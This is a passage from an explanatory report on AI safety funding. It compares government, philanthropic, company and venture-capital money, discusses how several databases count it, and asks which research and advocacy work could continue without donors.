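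The government total is mostly announced budgets, some covering several years. Canada's $36.5 million is for five years and Australia's $19.7 million for four, so together they provide about $12 million a year. The British total of $159 million includes the Alignment Project, a pooled research fund of over £27 million. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropies contribute to that fund, so part of the government total is private money.

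The larger problem is that the $764 million undercounts Open Philanthropy's grants. It includes only those the project recorded individually, which total $177 million across all years. To avoid double counting, the project keeps Open Philanthropy's higher yearly totals in a separate series, which stops at 2024. Coefficient Giving has since reported committing $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. With the $46 million counted for 2023, that is $565 million from one funder in three years.

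Governments have become major funders but have not overtaken philanthropy, even after a generous correction to their total. The $339 million government total may not fully include the UK institute's budget, which is about £50 million a year. Adding two more years of that budget brings the total to about $464 million.

Comparing the *Bulletin* with the *Genealogy* can't settle this, because the *Bulletin* is for people seeking grants and leaves government programs out of its totals. For the funders both cover, some figures match and others differ widely. Both report about $35 million from SFF and $10 million from Schmidt Sciences in 2025. But the *Genealogy* reports only $9 million from Longview across all years, while the *Bulletin* reports $60 million in 2025 alone.

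A third source lists much more money than either. *Announcing Trace*, from August 2026, introduced a database of $2.8 billion in AI safety funding, and by November the total had grown to $3.5 billion. Most of that increase must be newly found old grants. Manifund's *Trace* warns that AI assigned most of the subject labels and that some funders' totals are guesses. Any claim about who funds AI safety depends heavily on how thoroughly someone has searched for each kind of funder.

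### Governments, universities and companies as payers

The British government funds AI safety mainly through the AI Security Institute, which employs its own researchers, and the research agency ARIA, which pays others through a £59 million program on AI with mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA therefore has only one person in the headcount. Adding the institute's yearly budget of about $62 million to the 2025 table would put it roughly level with Longview and lower Coefficient Giving's share to 65%.

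American government money has gone mostly to universities, although Open Philanthropy paid for a quarter of the National Science Foundation (NSF)'s safety program. In late 2026 the NSF and the military research agency DARPA were inviting proposals for AI Forge, which offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on topics such as interpretability and AI control.

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, also concentrates on academics. Its first round divided about $10 million among 27 projects, an average of about $370,000 each. Grants like these bring AI safety into ordinary university departments. But Schmidt Sciences closed three calls for proposals in 2026 and had announced no winners by November. Michael Belinsky, who led the program, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July.

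AI companies are harder to include because they don't publish what they spend on safety. If each of the roughly 110 safety staff at the four big companies costs $1 million a year in pay and computing, which is only a guess, that would add $110 million. With that amount and the UK institute included in the 2025 table, Coefficient Giving's share would be 55%.

Companies also support outside researchers, often with computing instead of cash. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing worth $250 million over five years for safety and security research in Britain. Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Computing is expensive, so this helps, but a small nonprofit can't pay its staff in credits. The supplier also decides which models and tools researchers can use the credits on.

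Investors are a fairly new source of money. The *Genealogy* counts about $268 million in venture capital for five startups, including $50 million for Goodfire, which works on interpretability. Most of the others sell products that protect AI systems from attack. These companies can grow without donors if customers want what they sell.

### What could continue without donors

Company safety teams don't need philanthropy, and interpretability and training on human feedback would continue in industry without it. But that work would depend on company decisions. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that staff avoided some projects because they didn't expect permission to publish them, and Google DeepMind has cut back some of its interpretability research.

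Tenured professors could continue too, though without grants they would have fewer students and less computing power. Government institutes would keep testing models as long as politicians wanted them to. Both the British and American institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. The British one now emphasizes security, including AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks, so its priorities may move away from the movement's even if its budget grows.

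The nonprofits depend much more on Coefficient Giving. If all 585 nonprofit jobs were grant-funded, and Coefficient Giving paid for 72% of each organization's work, about 420 jobs, or 38% of the field, would depend on it. The true number could be much lower, because groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute have other backers, or higher, because Coefficient Giving supports many people at universities.

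Some nonprofit work could move to other employers. A researcher at Redwood who studies AI control could do similar work at the UK institute or an AI company. An independent evaluator such as METR would be harder to replace, because a company can't provide an outside check on itself. Governments could pay for independent testing, but they would have to be willing to publish results that embarrass companies they hope to attract.

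Training programs and small grants for newcomers also depend mainly on donors. Companies benefit from the people these programs train, but each has an incentive to let someone else pay, since graduates can work for a competitor.

Campaign groups have the fewest alternative sources of funding. PauseAI and ControlAI had about 30 staff between them in the 2025 count. AI companies are unlikely to pay people to campaign against their plans, and government agencies rarely fund groups that lobby for stricter laws. These groups will need either wealthy donors who share their views or many small donors.
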